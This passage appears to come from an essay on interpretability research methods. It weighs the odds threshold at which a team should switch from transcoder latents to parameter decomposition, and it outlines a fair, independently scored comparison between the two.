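The threshold also determines how strong a result must be to justify switching. A team that switches when the probability of a wrong unit reaches 60% needs odds of 1.5. If its current estimate is 43%, its odds are 0.75, so the next result must be at least twice as likely with a wrong unit as with a sound one. If its estimate is 20%, the result must be at least six times as likely. One more disappointing score from an unchecked tool is much weaker evidence than that.

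A comparison between transcoder latents and parts of the weights could help a team decide whether to switch. Both sides would train their methods on an ordinary model with several billion parameters, using the same computing budget and several seeds. Each side would choose half of the behaviors to explain. Both would then predict how particular edits change the model's answers on kinds of text neither has used, and a third group would score these predictions alongside those from neurons and random parts. If the weight parts did better than the latents on both halves and with every seed, a team that relies on transcoder latents should switch. If they did better only on the behaviors their own side had chosen, the two units may suit different purposes and the field should keep working on both. If neither did better than the random parts, the first step would be to check the scoring.

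Parameter decomposition has not passed such a test, but its results justify putting more people on it, especially those who would give up little by switching. A failed check on latents is a reason to run the comparison sooner. A team that abandons latents before any alternative has passed the test may only replace one bad unit with another.
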